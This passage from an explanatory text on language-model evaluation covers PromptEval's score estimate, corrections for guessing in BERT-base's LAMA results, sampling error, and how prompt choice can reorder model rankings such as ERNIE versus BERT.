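Here $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if the model answers question $j$ correctly with template $i$. PromptEval keeps the results it has observed and fills in the others with these predicted chances. For a test of $J$ questions, of which template $i$ has been tried on the set $J_i$, its estimated score is

$$\hat S_i=\frac{1}{J}\left(\sum_{j\in J_i}Y_{ij}+\sum_{j\notin J_i}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat\theta_i-\hat\beta_j)}}\right)$$

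The estimates for all the templates give the median and the range. The method adjusts for question difficulty, so it does not penalize a template that happened to get hard questions. More elaborate versions also include features of each template's text, so the estimate for one template can use results from similar ones.

On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the range of scores across 100 templates using only as many answers as it takes to run two to four templates in full. Estimating the median score took far fewer answers than estimating the best and worst scores. They also found that a model's overall MMLU score changed relatively little between templates, while its score on a single subject typically varied by about 10 points.

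The basic formula assumes that a good template helps with every question, but Sadrieh found that the fit between a particular wording and a particular question accounted for about half of the variation in individual results. PromptEval can still estimate average scores well if these mismatches roughly cancel out, but it does not reliably predict which facts a given template will bring out.

### A worked example with BERT-base

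The table lists the figures for BERT-base on LAMA's T-REx facts and shows how each should affect an estimate of what the model had stored. The last two rows use the hand-written templates.

| Measure | Score (%) | Effect on the estimate | Why it is not a strict bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written templates | 31.1 | Starting point | Includes lucky guesses and misses some stored facts |
| Weighted combination of prompts | 39.6 | Raises it | The weights can favour common answers |
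| At least one prompt succeeds | 52.6 | Raises it slightly | Gives the model dozens of chances to guess, and a new prompt might still bring out more |
| Always the most common answer | 22.0 | Lowers it | BERT may guess better or worse than this |
| Every distinct answer counts equally | 22.8 | Lowers it | Names can still give answers away |
| Hard facts only | 24.3 | Lowers it | Some hard facts may be guessable, and BERT may have stored some easy ones |

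With the majority baseline as the guessing rate $g$, the guessing formula gives

$$R=\frac{0.311-0.220}{1-0.220}\approx 0.12$$

so the hand-written templates retrieved about 12 percent of the facts. This assumes that retrieval and guessing are independent, meaning that a guess is as likely to be right for a fact the template misses as for one it retrieves. That may be false. If BERT mostly retrieved facts with common answers, fewer common answers would remain to guess. With a guessing rate of 15 percent on the remaining facts, the retrieved share would be 19 percent. If it mostly retrieved facts with unusual answers, the rate could be 27 percent and the share only 6.

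Other reasonable corrections give different results. Zhong and colleagues' naive Bayes classifier, which also uses words in the subjects' names, scored 24.6 percent. Using that as the guessing rate lowers the retrieved share to about 9 percent. If every distinct answer counts equally, the majority baseline is 2.2 percent and the formula gives a retrieved share of 21 percent. A third approach treats every right answer to an easy fact as a guess, which leaves BERT-base's right answers to hard facts, about 17 percent of the whole test.

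The hand-written templates therefore probably retrieved between 9 and 21 percent of the facts, well below the headline score of 31.1. BERT had presumably stored more facts than the templates retrieved, since better prompts also improved its results on facts that are hard to guess, but we can't tell from these figures how many more.

### Sampling error

A score from a limited number of questions is also uncertain because other questions would have given a different result. For a score $p$ on $n$ independent questions, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately

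$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

BERT-large scored 17.4 percent on LAMA's 305 SQuAD questions. With that many questions, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, which gives a plausible range of 13 to 22 percent. DrQA's 20-point lead on those questions is far too large to be chance, but a lead of two or three points could be. Running ten templates on the same 305 questions would reduce the uncertainty about wording, but not the uncertainty from the size of the sample.

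For the 34,039 T-REx facts, the margin of error is only about half a point, but it applies to other facts from the same 41 relations. If the relations are meant to represent factual knowledge in general, the sample size is 41, and accuracy varies greatly between relations. If the standard deviation between relations were 20 points, the margin would be about 6 points.

When two models answer the same questions, the margin of error for the difference between their scores depends on how often they disagree. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the first model alone gets 55 right and the second alone gets 45 right. The first leads by one point, but the margin of error is about two points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

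### Why two lower bounds do not rank two models

Even if two scores are true lower bounds, the model with the higher score may know less. If one model scores 40 percent and another scores 30, the first may know 45 percent of the facts and the second 60. Using the same template for both doesn't solve this, because it may suit one model better than the other.

Jiang and colleagues compared BERT-base with ERNIE, a similar model that also has separate vectors for the people, places and things in a text. With the hand-written templates, ERNIE scored 32.1 percent and BERT 31.1. With the best combinations of prompts, they scored 43.8 and 39.6, so ERNIE's lead grew from 1.0 point to 4.2. The researchers suggested that better prompts can make differences between strong models clearer.

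However, each model had its own prompt weights. The next table shows what happened when both models used the same ones.

| Prompt weights | ERNIE (%) | BERT-base (%) | ERNIE's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned on BERT | 40.5 | 39.6 | 0.9 |
| Learned on ERNIE | 43.8 | 39.5 | 4.3 |
| Each model's own | 43.8 | 39.6 | 4.2 |

ERNIE leads in every row, but the size of its lead depends on the prompts. A tester who tuned the prompts only on BERT would have concluded that the models were almost equal. Part of the larger lead may also come from better guessing, since the weights can favour common answers.

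The choice of facts can reverse the ranking of two models. KnowBert, another model with added information about entities, scored 26.2 percent with the hand-written templates, below BERT, although its developers had found it better than BERT. Jiang and colleagues think this is probably because the developers' test included multi-token names and answers, while LAMA's answers are all single tokens.

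Rankings of newer models are also fragile. Romanou and colleagues found that small changes to prompts could reorder leading models, and in Parupudi's tests four of the 12 models came first in at least one set-up. Gemma4-31b came first 16 times and qwen3-14b 8 times, usually by wide margins. The other two models each came first only once, one by a single question and the other by three. Numbering the options instead of lettering them moved first place from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b.

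A fairer comparison gives both models the same templates and the same budget for finding their own best prompts, corrects both scores for guessing, and reports how often each model leads. Parupudi recommends comparing models only on questions whose result stays the same for both models across all 26 set-ups. On those questions, neighbouring models in the ranking differed by at most one right answer. But a question whose result never changes is probably either very easy or very hard for the model, so two models of similar strength would probably tie on such questions even if one knew more.
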